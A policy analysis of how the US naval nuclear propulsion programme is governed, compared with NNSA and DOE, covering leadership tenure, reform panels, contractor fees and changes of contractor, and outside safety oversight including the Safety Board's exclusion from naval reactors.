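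A later president can normally cancel an executive order, but Congress wrote this one into law in 1984, so only Congress can change it. In December 2025, Congress moved the provision to the part of the US Code that covers the armed forces, according to Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*.

### How long DOE's leaders stay

Neither the Energy Secretary nor the NNSA administrator has a fixed term. The 16 confirmed Energy Secretaries who had left office by January 2025 served an average of 2.9 years, and the longest-serving, Steven Chu, stayed for 4.3 years. NNSA's first six confirmed administrators averaged 3.5 years, and the longest-serving, Thomas D'Agostino, stayed for 5.4 years. NNSA has been without a confirmed administrator for more than four of its 26 years.

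The director of Naval Reactors has an official term of eight years. A director can leave early, but even one who left after four years would have served longer than the average head of NNSA or DOE.

Short terms are especially a problem for projects that take a decade. The Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12 will not start operating until 2034, and the people who approved its original budget will have left their posts long before then. Laboratory staff, by contrast, often stay when NNSA changes its administrator, and even when DOE replaces their contractor, so those who dislike a reform can reasonably expect to outlast the person who ordered it.

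### Why Congress created NNSA

In 1999, a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage at Los Alamos added to Congress's worries about safety and project management at the weapons sites. A group of presidential advisers on intelligence had proposed ways to reorganise the weapons programme. Mac Thornberry, a Texas congressman involved in creating NNSA, told a March 2014 hearing that Congress took the more conservative option and did not set up a fully independent agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (House Armed Services Committee, *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel*, 2015).

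Congress made the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) a "semi-autonomous" agency within DOE. It had its own administrator and headquarters staff, who answered to the Energy Secretary and not to the department's other officials. Congress wanted to protect the weapons programme from the rest of DOE's bureaucracy while keeping a Cabinet member in charge.

John Dingell, a senior House Democrat, warned that the new agency would not solve the management problems and would probably make them worse. His colleague Diana DeGette recalled the warning at a 2016 hearing, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee published as *DOE for the 21st Century* (2017).

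The law that created NNSA put Naval Reactors inside it but protected the office from the reorganisation. A clause, reproduced by OpenJurist, kept the 1982 order in full force despite almost anything else in the new law. The clause includes no reason, but Congress probably saw no need to change an office that was working well, since the scandal was about the weapons laboratories.

### The Augustine–Mies panel

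In 2012 three intruders broke into Y-12. The break-in exposed failures of oversight there and led Congress to order another review. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2013 created a panel to examine how NNSA and its sites performed and to consider alternatives. Its co-chairmen were Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. The other ten members included four former members of Congress, a former director of Los Alamos, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Admiral Kirkland Donald, a former director of Naval Reactors.

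The panel presented its first findings in spring 2014. According to Augustine and Mies, in *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, the "NNSA experiment" had failed, and the weapons programme had five "systemic disorders":

- Presidents, Congress and military leaders had paid too little attention to nuclear weapons since the Cold War.
- Semi-autonomy had led to redundant offices, confused authority and weak accountability.
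- DOE and NNSA lacked sound management. Too many people could stop important work, and the officials responsible for it often found that others ignored or overturned their decisions.
- Relations between NNSA and its contractors had become distant and often hostile.
- NNSA and the Defense Department had no affordable joint plan for the future of nuclear weapons.

When the House subcommittee asked for examples of leaders' inattention to nuclear weapons, Augustine cited a long-term plan for the country's warheads. The Nuclear Weapons Council, on which DOE and the Defense Department both sit, had approved the plan, but within a month NNSA said it could not carry it out.

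The panel praised Naval Reactors for "world class performance" in developing and supporting propulsion systems. This praise took up one sentence of the testimony and cited no data, and the panel included the office's former director. The panel's criticism of NNSA has much stronger support, because dozens of earlier studies had found similar problems. Many of the problems were older than NNSA, as Mies told the House subcommittee.

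The panel also concluded that NNSA's fundamental problems were "cultural more than organizational", and that reorganising was the easy part. After the break-in at Y-12, for example, the contractor lost its contract and some of its employees lost their jobs. Augustine had also helped to investigate the break-in, and as far as he could find out, the government employees involved had either moved to other posts or faced no action.

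Augustine thought civil service rules made it too hard to remove people who were not up to their jobs. Naval Reactors dealt with this partly by treating an engineer's first tour at headquarters as a trial. NNSA would have had more trouble doing this with senior managers who had already been in government for decades.

### What the panel wanted instead

*Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* (Mies, 2016), which explained the panel's November 2014 final report to Congress, called it naive to think that creating a semi-autonomous agency would be a lasting solution on its own. No Energy Secretary was likely to give up control of work that took more than 40% of the department's budget and carried serious safety and security risks. The Secretary also had to certify the condition of the weapons to the president every year.

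DOE's headquarters staff therefore continued to oversee much of the same work as NNSA's staff. Tim Murphy, who chaired the 2016 hearing, complained that the reform had in some respects made things more complicated by adding offices, audits and lines of reporting.

The panel wanted Congress to replace NNSA with an Office of Nuclear Security inside DOE, and rejected a fully independent agency. The Secretary would set policy and a director would carry it out. The director would serve for at least six years, decide which risks to accept, and appoint senior officials without Senate confirmation. Any new DOE rules that affected the weapons sites would need the director's agreement. DOE would eliminate the overlapping headquarters staffs.

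This would have given the weapons programme a leader somewhat like the director of Naval Reactors, but with less power. The new director could have blocked a safety rule but not written one. The Defense Department would also have remained a separate customer, whereas the director of Naval Reactors works for both the Navy and DOE.

The panel praised Naval Reactors but did not want the weapons sites to copy its inspections. It recommended fewer audits and inspections at the weapons sites, and changes to the staffing and procedures of the field offices, because it thought officials spent too much time checking compliance with detailed requirements. Naval Reactors' field offices had carried out 919 formal audits in three years. The panel's praise is consistent with its call for fewer audits if those at the weapons sites were mostly of paperwork.

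Congress did not adopt the main proposal. NNSA still exists, and its administrator still has no fixed term.

### Reforms from 2016 to 2026

In 2016, at the direction of Congress, the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration set up a panel to track NNSA's progress. In one of its early reports, the panel gave much of the credit for recent improvements to Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who had become administrator in February 2018. The National Academies said that she had pushed energetically for partnership and a focus on the mission, and that NNSA appeared to be on a promising path.

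In their final review, in October 2020, the National Academies were cautiously optimistic, provided that NNSA measured its progress and made the changes permanent. They still considered the number of overseers a problem. They found that several DOE offices, GAO, the Safety Board, the Defense Department and state regulators all inspected the sites or asked them for information, and that nobody had systematically weighed the benefits of this oversight against the burden.

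The reviewers wanted the administrator to have a fixed term. According to ExchangeMonitor, they pointed to the six-year minimum that the Augustine–Mies panel had recommended but did not choose a length themselves. Gordon-Hagerty, the administrator at the time, resigned on 6 November, within weeks of the review.

Her successor, Jill Hruby, started another reform effort, the Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative, in January 2022. Its report that September suggested giving contractors more authority and made 18 recommendations on subjects such as recruitment, project management and contracting. NNSA turned these into 15 reforms and considered 11 complete by September 2024. One reform exempted low-risk, ordinary buildings from DOE's project management order, and NNSA tried it on an emergency operations centre.

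GAO assessed the initiative in February 2025. It examined six reforms in areas it considered vulnerable to waste and mismanagement, and compared NNSA's plans with good practice for reforming an agency. The plans did best on attention from leaders. Most were weaker on setting goals, collecting data and monitoring results, so NNSA could not tell whether the reforms were solving the problems that had prompted them. NNSA had also disbanded the structure it used to report on the reforms without deciding how to oversee further improvements. NNSA accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

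NNSA had called most of the reforms complete without a way to check whether they had worked. At Naval Reactors, the field office did follow-up checks on fault reports that contractors had closed, and a contractor that closed one without a way to tell whether the fix had worked would have failed the check.

Hruby left office when the presidency changed hands, 17 days before GAO's report came out. NNSA then had an acting head for eight months, until Brandon Williams took over in September 2025. Williams has a different emphasis again. In an interview for *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA's 'business as usual'* (Salem, 2026), he described NNSA as a production organisation that had neglected production since the Cold War. He had decided to rebid the contract for making plutonium pits at Savannah River and to look for commercial partners for the agency's lithium work. He said that both decisions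 carried a lot of risk and that there was "a lot of resistance".

Williams pointed to recent progress on several warheads as evidence that the new emphasis was working. It is too early to judge the contracting decisions. If Williams serves as long as the average administrator, he will leave in early 2029, before some of the biggest projects are finished.

### Why a separate structure was not enough

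In 2014 Mike Rogers, who chaired the House subcommittee, asked the Augustine–Mies panel for solutions that did not depend on particular people. Later events at NNSA showed the need for such solutions, as two administrators in a row began reforms that reviewers thought had some promise, then left before anyone could show that the changes had lasted.

Longer terms for administrators would probably have helped, but D'Agostino's record suggests that they would not have been enough. He served longer than any other administrator, yet the break-in at Y-12 happened near the end of his term. The panel then found confusion over who was in charge, which an administrator could not fix just by staying longer.

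NNSA's separate structure left its administrator with less control than the director of Naval Reactors has. DOE's other offices continued to write rules and check NNSA's work, and NNSA's main customer was in another department. The director of Naval Reactors can settle a conflict between the Navy's needs and a laboratory's capacity within one office, while a similar conflict at NNSA can become a dispute between two Cabinet departments.

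NNSA also had too few staff who could judge the contractors' engineering, and a new structure could not fix that. In 2016 Mies repeated his earlier view that good people can overcome a poor organisation, but a better organisation cannot make up for poorly trained people.

Costs rose steeply on Naval Reactors' spent fuel project in Idaho, even though the program had a single director with a long term and wide powers.

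Naval Reactors' independence may also be partly a result of its success. Reagan's order preserved arrangements that already had a good reputation, and Congress protected them again in 1999. If the office had been performing badly, Congress might well have reorganised it along with everything else. Success can't fully explain the independence, because Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission from 1949, before the office had built a reactor. But the correlation between independence and good results probably overstates how much independence would help a weaker organisation.

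### The case against one powerful director

The director of Naval Reactors both runs the programme and sets its safety rules. In 1981 GAO recommended nearly the opposite for DOE, that its safety staff be independent of production managers. A director under pressure to deliver a submarine on time has a reason to interpret a safety rule leniently, and the Safety Board has no authority to investigate.

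An office that can write its own rules can leave out those it considers unnecessary, and it will sometimes be wrong. The spent fuel project has had a mild version of this problem, because Naval Reactors' own project rules allowed it to go without an independent analysis of the rising costs.

Job security protects the director from political pressure to cut corners, but it would also make a bad director hard to remove. The Energy Secretary and the Navy Secretary would both have to agree to end the eight-year term early. Because the term is as long as two presidential terms, a newly elected president might have to work with someone else's choice for years.

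The requirement for experience in naval propulsion rules out political appointees who know nothing about reactors, but it creates a further risk because nearly every plausible candidate has learned the job within the same small programme. Such a director may overlook the same problems as others in the programme and then help to choose the next generation of staff. Naval Reactors can still change its approach, as it did when it handed demolition work to DOE's cleanup office.

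Supporters of the system can reply that it makes responsibility unusually clear. If a naval reactor failed, Congress would know whom to question, whereas after the Y-12 break-in even one of the investigators struggled to find out what had happened to the officials involved. A director who serves eight years is also more likely to face the consequences of an early decision. But the newest submarine reactors should last 33 years, so many problems would still appear under a successor.

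Naval Reactors' good record on radiation doses has continued under several directors since Rickover, so the office's performance has not depended entirely on him. This is good evidence that the system works under competent leaders, but much weaker evidence about what would happen under an incompetent one, who would have the same powers and might hold them for eight years.

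## Contracts, fees and changes of contractor

The director of Naval Reactors can give a laboratory orders, but a company employs the people who carry them out. The contract sets how much that company earns and how easily the government can replace it. Naval Reactors pays its laboratory contractor a fixed fee, while NNSA pays the operator of Los Alamos partly according to an annual performance rating.

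### What one bad rating costs

Both contracts reimburse the contractor's allowable costs, so the fee is roughly its profit. The two sides agree on a fixed fee in advance, and it normally doesn't depend on the contractor's performance. For an award fee, NNSA writes a plan before each year that sets goals and a maximum payment for each. When the year ends, it rates the contractor on every goal and pays a percentage of the maximum.

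The table shows public figures for what Triad, the operator of Los Alamos, earned in fiscal year 2024 (Robbins, 2024, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*).

| Part of the fee | Available | Score | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $11.1 million | 94% | $10.5 million |
| Global nuclear security | $2.8 million | 92% | $2.6 million |
| Science and technology | $2.8 million | 100% | $2.8 million |
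| Mission enablement | $7.0 million | 83% | $5.8 million |
| Leadership | $4.2 million | 90% | $3.8 million |
| All award fees | $27.8 million | 91% | $25.4 million |
| Fixed fees | $25.1 million | None | $25.1 million |
| Total | $52.9 million | | $50.4 million |

The mission enablement goal covers the running of the site, including safety and security. If NNSA had scored it at zero, Triad would have collected $44.7 million, which is $5.8 million, or about 11%, less than it did. A milder criticism that lowered the score by ten percentage points would have cost Triad only $0.7 million.

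In 2025 NNSA made construction a separate goal for Triad, with $4.3 million in fee attached. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) said that many high-priority projects were late and over budget, and that the contractor had often shown little urgency about them. NNSA scored the goal at 75%, which cost Triad about $1.1 million. Triad still got an overall rating of "Very Good" and 89% of the award fee. Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* reported that the contractor at Savannah River also got "Very Good" that year, although NNSA said it had underperformed on the new plutonium plant.

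### The penalty for the 2014 accident

A serious accident can cost a contractor much more. After the waste drum from Los Alamos burst in 2014, NNSA cut the operator's fee for the year from a possible $63.4 million to $6.25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). The laboratory scored zero for operations and infrastructure.

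That zero can't account for the whole cut. The fixed fee alone was about $17 million, according to the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico's press release *More WIPP Fallout* (2014), which includes the laboratory director's memo to staff. NNSA must therefore have also taken back most of the fixed fee, which the contract allowed after a failure this serious. It also refused the contractor a one-year extension and cancelled another that the contractor had already earned.

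A government that pays only fixed fees can still punish a contractor for a disaster. It gives up the annual deductions for ordinary weaknesses, but those are small at Los Alamos.

Even the 2014 penalty was small compared with the damage. Nuclear Watch New Mexico put the cost of reopening the repository at half a billion dollars and expected it to double. NNSA had also been lenient with the same contractor before. The contractor scored 68% for 2012, below the 80% it needed for a contract extension, but an NNSA official waived the requirement and granted the extension. Nuclear Watch New Mexico learned of the waiver only by suing for the full evaluation.

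### Who has run the sites

Westinghouse ran Bettis and General Electric ran Knolls from the late 1940s into the 1990s, mostly without competition. Naval Reactors later put both laboratories under Bechtel. In 2018 it held an open competition for contracts worth about $30 billion over ten years and chose Fluor (Naval Reactors, 2018). Fluor and Bechtel were the only bidders, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor.

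Fluor's contract with DOE ran for five years with an option for five more, and the government extended it to 2028 (Fluor, 2023). The Navy has a separate contract with Fluor, also with a fixed fee, which it was renewing one year at a time in 2020, according to GovConWire's *Fluor Subsidiary Gets $1.1B Modification on US Naval Nuclear Propulsion Support Contract*. Naval Reactors therefore doesn't rely only on long extensions.

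The University of California ran Los Alamos on its own from 1943 until June 2006, in its later years for about $8 million a year. After a series of security and management failures, DOE opened the contract to other bidders. A for-profit partnership led by the university and Bechtel won it, and the partnership earned $51.9 million in 2013. NNSA's *FY 2009 Performance Evaluation Report* (2009) described the new contract as a change of philosophy: NNSA would specify what it wanted and dictate less. This change moved Los Alamos further from the way Naval Reactors treats its laboratories.

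Triad took over Los Alamos in 2018. Its main partners are the research organisation Battelle, Texas A&M University and the University of California, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Management Program Moves Ahead Without Protests*. The University of California has thus had a share in every operator since 1943, so no change of contractor has replaced everyone responsible for how the laboratory was run.

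At Hanford, General Electric ran nearly the whole site until the 1960s, when the Atomic Energy Commission began to split the work. Today Bechtel is responsible for building the waste treatment plant, while other companies manage the tanks, clean up groundwater and old buildings, and provide site services. DOE can replace one of them without disturbing the rest, but it has to coordinate the work that passes between them. If waste reaches the treatment plant late or in the wrong condition, the companies sending and receiving it can blame each other.

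Los Alamos now also divides its work, with a separate contractor for the cleanup of old waste. The Department of Energy's *FY 2025 Fee Determination Scorecard* shows that part of that company's award fee depends on measurable results. This makes the fee less subjective, but it can reward haste. A bonus for waste volume would have added to the deadline pressure at Los Alamos before the 2014 accident.

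### What a change of contractor disrupts

Most employees keep their jobs when a contractor changes, but their managers may not. *Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Barela, Ho and colleagues, 2022), the report of NNSA's Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative, drew on interviews with more than 250 people at headquarters and the sites. It reports that a competition takes up the leaders' attention for about two years, the year before the bids and the year of the handover. Between 70 and 120 people at each site have to leave or reapply for their posts. Some people just below them turn down promotion, especially after the fourth year of a five-year contract, because a senior job may end with the contract.

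Naval Reactors allowed about three months for the handover from Bechtel to Fluor. It began building the spent fuel facility in Idaho in September 2018, the last month of Bechtel's contract, so Fluor inherited a project whose budget had been proposed before it became the site's operator. That was an awkward time to start construction, though Fluor did not mention the handover among the causes it later gave for the overruns.

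### Fees and candour about faults

A contractor on an award fee risks lower pay when it reports its own faults, because the people who receive the reports also set the fee. A fixed fee weakens this incentive to stay silent but does not remove it, because the contractor still wants its contract extended. Naval Reactors' contractors would have found it harder to persuade staff to report so many trivial faults if the reports could have cost the company money.

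After the drum accident, NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report (PER)* (2014) praised the laboratory for disclosing its shortcomings openly and credited it with finding and fixing some procurement problems. But NNSA treated the laboratory's breaches of hazardous waste law as making the accident worse, even though the laboratory had reported them itself. That was reasonable, because otherwise a contractor could escape any penalty by confessing, but it meant that candour offered little protection when the consequences were serious.

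Smaller faults are a better test of whether a contractor will hide problems to protect its fee, since it has a real chance of hiding them. In 2025 NNSA complained that Triad had been slow to tell NNSA's local staff about drone incursions and some unplanned releases that Triad had to report to the state. NNSA blamed poor information sharing at the site, and there is no evidence that anyone delayed the news to protect the fee.

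Ratings can also be too generous when they rely on contractors' self-assessments. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, the contractor at Y-12 rated its own management of security "excellent" in the evaluation before the 2012 break-in, and NNSA approved the evaluation and paid the fee.

### The 2022 advice and NNSA's response

Barela and colleagues concluded that award fees and short extensions were wrong for what should be long partnerships. Neither most of the workforce nor the most senior managers at the sites cared about the award fee. It mattered to the parent companies, whose boards wanted high scores, and this could pull a laboratory's leaders away from the government's priorities. Senior leaders at all but one of the sites said their parent companies brought no substantial or lasting benefit.

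Many interviewees also thought the ratings were subjective and gave too much weight to the latest incident. Headquarters sometimes disagreed with the field office, so a contractor's final evaluation could differ from what it had been told during the year.

The team advised NNSA to plan a return to fixed fees but keep award fees for complex construction projects. It also recommended five-year contracts, with five-year extensions for good performance. This advice deserves some weight because federal staff and contractors agreed on much of it. But contractors benefit from longer contracts and guaranteed fees, and the team had no data on whether sites with fixed fees performed better.

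NNSA took the advice on contract length more seriously than the advice on fees. It extended nearly all its contracts to their maximum terms, according to GAO's *Fully Incorporating Leading Practices for Agency Reform Would Benefit Enhanced Mission Delivery* (2025). At Los Alamos it exercised five option periods at once, which keeps Triad as the contractor until October 2028, according to GovConWire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security's Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period*. A new contract for Pantex, signed in June 2024, runs for five years and can be extended three times, by five years each. NNSA plans to study it as a model for other contracts.

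It kept award fees, however. Officials told GAO that federal rules would make an all-fixed fee smaller as a percentage, and therefore too weak an incentive. That reason doesn't really address the 2022 team's finding that the award fee motivated few of the people doing the work. A smaller fee might discourage bidders, but that is a separate problem from motivating the workforce.

NNSA had already reduced the share of the fee that depended on performance. At Los Alamos in 2008, the award fee on offer was $51.3 million, more than twice the fixed fee of $22.0 million, according to NNSA (2008). By 2024, the award fee on offer was only about a quarter larger than the main fixed fee.

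### The case for competition

A company that can't lose its contract has less reason to improve. NNSA can criticise it every year, but losing $1 million in fees over a bad review won't worry a large parent company much, whereas losing a site that brings in $50 million a year in fees might. Competition also lets the government compare management teams and their plans before it commits to one for a decade.

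Higher fees seem to attract bidders. NNSA's procurement office told the 2022 team that many more companies had competed since the agency introduced award fees, and officials told GAO that each of the six competitions since 2015 had drawn two to five proposals. Naval Reactors, which pays a fixed fee, received two proposals in 2018. The next test will be Savannah River, where the current operator's final option expires in September 2027 (Bennet, 2026, *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027*). NNSA has already invited bids to replace the operator.

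The partnership that took over Los Alamos in 2006 came to earn more than six times the university's fee, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico saw no better management in return. The increase is a weaker objection than it looks, because the whole fee in 2024 was only about 1% of the laboratory's current budget. A new operator that cut costs by 2% would save more than a fee of that size.

The university's long tenure may well have made Los Alamos complacent, but the failures continued under the new operator. The plutonium facility shut down in 2013, seven years after the competition, and the drum burst in 2014.

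### Why long tenure did less harm at the naval laboratories

Westinghouse kept the Bettis contract for about half a century, and Naval Reactors' reputation grew during those years, most likely because the pressure on the company came from its customer. Harvey (2014), a former official of both NNSA and the Pentagon, wrote in *John Harvey on NNSA and the DOE/DOD Relationship* that Naval Reactors keeps its own expert federal staff and uses companies for support, without giving them responsibility for making the whole system work. In his view, NNSA concentrated on whether contractors complied with their contracts and gave too little attention to results. An office that can't judge the work has to wait for the contract to expire and hope that the next company is better, whereas an office that inspects the work every day can demand a correction the same week.

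Naval Reactors also had two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, which were run by different companies and audited each other. If Bettis had become slack, its overseers could have compared it with Knolls. Both laboratories worked for a single customer, whereas managers at Los Alamos had other sponsors and could take their complaints to Congress.

The contrast may be smaller than it looks. Naval Reactors had no reason to replace companies that satisfied it, so their long tenure was partly a result of good performance. Its contractors could also be complacent. General Electric was running Knolls during the 1986 asbestos failure, and it kept the contract after the laboratory changed its methods.

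## Outside regulators and the Safety Board's exclusion from naval reactors

Few people outside Naval Reactors and its contractors check whether a naval laboratory is safe. A commercial power plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can withdraw it. The naval laboratories don't need a licence, and the weapons sites mostly don't either. But since 1988 the weapons sites have had an outside adviser, the Safety Board, which has no role at the naval sites.

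### Why Congress created the Safety Board

During the Cold War, the government shielded weapons production from independent oversight so it could make as many weapons as possible. Workers, nearby communities and the environment suffered serious harm as a result, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). By the late 1980s, residents and workers were pressing for change, and revelations of reckless operations had embarrassed DOE.

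The 1986 Chernobyl accident added to the alarm. A DNFSB (2026) summary of the Board's work lists poor training, poor management and faulty reactor design among the accident's causes. American critics had similar worries about DOE's reactors, and Hanford's N-Reactor, like the one at Chernobyl, had a graphite core.

In September 1988, Congress created the Board as an independent agency within the executive branch, to advise rather than regulate. The U.S. Code still describes the Energy Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the weapons sites.

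DOE later proposed putting these sites under outside regulators. In 1997 Congress told the Board to study the idea and identify which facilities resembled those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already regulated. Almost 30 years later, the Secretary of Energy still regulates the sites.

### What the Board can and cannot do

The President appoints the Board's five members, who must be experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three can belong to the same party, and none can have a significant financial relationship with DOE or its contractors. According to DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), the Board can:

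- review DOE's safety standards and how well the sites apply them;
- investigate events and practices that may endanger workers or the public;
- review the design of a new nuclear facility before construction starts;
- station its own inspectors at the sites, where it now has 14;
- subpoena witnesses and documents;
- recommend safety measures to the Energy Secretary, who must respond;
- require the Secretary to report to it, including on classified subjects.

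The Secretary can reject the Board's recommendations. The Board cannot give orders to a site or its contractor, and by law its reviews may not delay construction. It also has no authority over the safety of the weapons, although it has a right to any information about them that it needs for its other work.

A dispute over Savannah River shows how these powers work. The site has facilities for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons, and the Board worried that an earthquake followed by a fire could expose nearby workers to it. DOE rejected the Board's formal recommendation, so in October 2023 the Board used its reporting power to require an annual report and briefing on what DOE was doing to reduce the danger. The requirement was legally binding, but when DOE missed the April 2026 deadline, the Board could do little except complain to the Secretary and Congress.

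The Board's influence therefore depends heavily on whether DOE is willing to listen, as its Y-12 office was after the Board's criticism in 1994.

### The clause that excludes Naval Reactors

The law limits the Board to "defense nuclear facilities". The U.S. Code's definition of that term excludes "any facility or activity covered by Executive Order No. 12344", the 1982 order that set out the powers of the director of Naval Reactors. The Board therefore has no authority over Bettis, Knolls, the prototype reactors or the naval facility in Idaho.

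The statute does not explain the exclusion. Two reasons are plausible, though both are inferences from the timing. Congress had written the 1982 order into law only four years earlier, and a board that reviewed the director's safety rules would have weakened the arrangement Congress had chosen to protect. The scandals that led to the Board's creation were also about the weapons sites.

In December 1991, Congress amended the same definition to bring the assembly and testing of nuclear explosives within the Board's remit, but it left the naval exclusion in place. GAO had published its favourable review of the naval laboratories four months earlier, so Congress may well have seen no problem to fix.

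### Why the sites with a Board have the worse record

When Congress created the Safety Board, the sites it was to oversee already had contaminated groundwater and reactors of doubtful safety. Naval Reactors, which the Board does not oversee, already had its good reputation by then. The Board's sites have had more serious problems than those without a Board, but this doesn't show that outside oversight is useless, because the two groups were so different from the start.

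Comparing the weapons sites before and after 1988 would be fairer, but most weapons production stopped around the time the Board began work, so DOE's radiation doses would have fallen steeply even without it.

Individual cases are more informative, and their results are mixed. The Board prompted DOE to set standard qualifications for its technical staff, but it did not prevent the waste drum from bursting at Los Alamos, or the later glove box fires that its own inspectors considered preventable. The Board seems better at finding faults than at getting them fixed, which is unsurprising because its role is advisory.

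Naval Reactors and DOE both regulate themselves, but Naval Reactors has a good safety record and DOE has a poor one. Something other than self-regulation must explain the difference, so Naval Reactors' record does not show that safety is better without an outside regulator.

### The outside checks that Naval Reactors does have

Naval Reactors is subject to some outside inspection. GAO found in 1991 that the programme had historically been exempt from most oversight, but that federal and state environmental agencies had recently gained access to its sites. The table shows the inspections GAO counted from January 1988 to June 1990 at the Knolls sites and to August 1990 at the others.

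| Site | Inspector | Inspections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knolls and Kesselring | Environmental Protection Agency, sometimes with New York State | 7 | Two deficiencies |
| Knolls and Kesselring | New York's environmental department | 24 | Nothing reportable |
| Windsor | Environmental Protection Agency | 2 | One violation |
| Bettis | Environmental Protection Agency | 3 | No violation mentioned |
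| Bettis | Pennsylvania's environmental department | 2 | Notice of violation over groundwater |
| Idaho | Environmental Protection Agency, once with Idaho | 3 | No enforcement action against the naval site |

New York's inspectors came without warning and tested the water leaving the sites. The state's health department also monitored the air nearby for radiation and helped test the Mohawk River, which runs past Knolls.

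These inspections total 41 at most, or fewer if GAO counted some joint visits twice, while Naval Reactors' own field offices carried out hundreds of formal audits a year. The environmental agencies also looked mainly at air, water and waste, and it wasn't their job to judge whether a reactor would shut down safely.

Naval Reactors often asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to review a reactor design or a proposed modification, and it acted on some of the comments. The Commission had the expertise, but it was acting as a consultant, because Naval Reactors decided what to submit and which comments to accept.

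GAO's review went much further, because the auditors could see everything, including classified documents. They also spoke to a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and to two organisations outside government: the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The review's findings were reassuring, and GAO made no recommendations. But this was a single review that Congress had to request, whereas the Safety Board's inspectors work at the weapons sites all the time.

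### A complaint about safety documents in 2015

The next detailed outside look at nuclear safety in the naval laboratories began in August 2015, when a former employee complained to DOE's Inspector General that Naval Reactors did not have an adequate "safety basis" for all its nuclear facilities. Every DOE nuclear facility needs a safety basis, a set of documents that analyse what could go wrong and specify the controls that should prevent it. The former employee also alleged that the programme had failed to update existing documents and had ignored DOE's safety rules when it made major modifications.

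The auditors worked from January to November 2016. They examined documents at Bettis and Knolls and interviewed officials from Kesselring, but did not list the Idaho spent-fuel facility among the places they covered. DOE's main nuclear safety regulation does not apply to Naval Reactors, so they used it only as a benchmark.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities* (2016) found nothing to suggest that the programme's safety policies or practices were inadequate. Of the three claims it examined, it partly substantiated the one about out-of-date documents and rejected the other two.

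The same office had been much more critical of Los Alamos. In 2010 it found that the laboratory had not updated or fully implemented its safety analyses for five of its 14 nuclear facilities. Five years later, it found some improvement but also significant, long-standing safety deficiencies. Naval Reactors clearly did better, although the auditors cautioned that their review was limited and might have missed some weaknesses.

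The audit also showed that Naval Reactors could be slow to correct its own procedures. In 2011 it compared them with DOE's regulation and found several major differences. By 2016 it had dealt with two, by sorting its facilities according to how severe an accident could be and by requiring an early safety analysis for new facilities. It had not decided whether to combine each site's safety documents or whether to change how it handled newly discovered safety questions. Officials did not consider these matters urgent.

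Another difference, more relevant to safety, was in the accident analyses. Naval Reactors estimated in its documents the radiation dose from an accident at the site boundary, where the nearest member of the public might be. DOE's standard also called for analyzing the consequences for people on the site, who would be closer to the accident. Naval Reactors was considering adopting that standard but had postponed the work.

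The employee had raised similar concerns inside the programme in May 2015 and resigned in July. Officials said the employee had agreed before leaving that a proposed action plan would be enough. But the employee complained to the Inspector General the month after resigning, which casts some doubt on how satisfied they were. Naval Reactors then postponed the plan until 2017 because other work had higher priority.

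Naval Reactors gave managers at Knolls a week to respond to a deficiency, but it left some gaps in its own procedures open for about five years. An unsafe practice needs faster action than scattered paperwork, so the faults are not really comparable. But nobody outside the programme could set Naval Reactors a deadline, and the Inspector General could only suggest that it finish the plan.

### The case against self-regulation

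Self-regulation can cause problems even at a reasonably safe site, as it did at Knolls. Until GAO investigated and rejected allegations of unsafe conditions there, people living near the laboratory had little way of checking them and had to trust assurances from the organisation they suspected.

Secrecy made outside oversight harder. The director of Naval Reactors sets the programme's classification rules as well as its safety rules. Even unclassified information about how naval reactors work, or how their crews train, can be illegal to publish. GAO read thousands of classified documents and picked out 11 that it thought did not need classification. Naval Reactors' classifiers agreed that six contained no classified information. They moved two others to a less strict category, which still kept them from the public.

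The classified information in these documents was fairly mundane. One incident report described a large crane in Idaho that moved ten feet in a high wind because nobody had secured it properly. The report about the vending machine shock was also classified.

GAO had selected the 11 documents because they looked doubtful, so the error rate among all the documents it read must have been far lower than six in 11. GAO also found no sign that Naval Reactors was using classification to hide its failures, since unclassified documents described asbestos problems, chemical spills and radioactive contamination. It concluded that the programme was simply very cautious about foreign governments learning about its technology.

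Excessive secrecy does harm even without bad intentions. GAO thought the programme's inability to release information or discuss its work had contributed to public mistrust, especially around Knolls. The crane report would probably have worried few people if it had been public, but an organisation that keeps trivial incidents secret gives its neighbours good reason to wonder what else it is withholding.

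Self-regulation could also fail without anyone outside noticing. If Naval Reactors' standards slipped, its own staff would be the first to know, and they might be part of the problem. An outside inspector with a right to see the documents would be more likely to notice early.

### The case for self-regulation

Expertise is probably the best argument for letting Naval Reactors regulate itself. Someone who reviews a naval reactor has to understand how it behaves in a ship that may come under attack, and most people with that knowledge have worked in the programme. A new regulator would have to recruit from Naval Reactors, which would make it less independent, or use people who knew less about the reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviews show that this gap in knowledge can be overcome.

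Naval Reactors also has a strong reason of its own to avoid accidents. Its ships visit ports in more than 50 countries and US dependencies, which accept them on the assurance that crews follow the same safety practices as at home. After a serious reactor accident, the Navy could lose access to many of those ports. But that risk also gives the programme a reason not to disclose embarrassing faults.

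Outside oversight also takes up time, as the National Academies found at the weapons sites. Another inspector at Bettis might mostly repeat work the field office already does every day.

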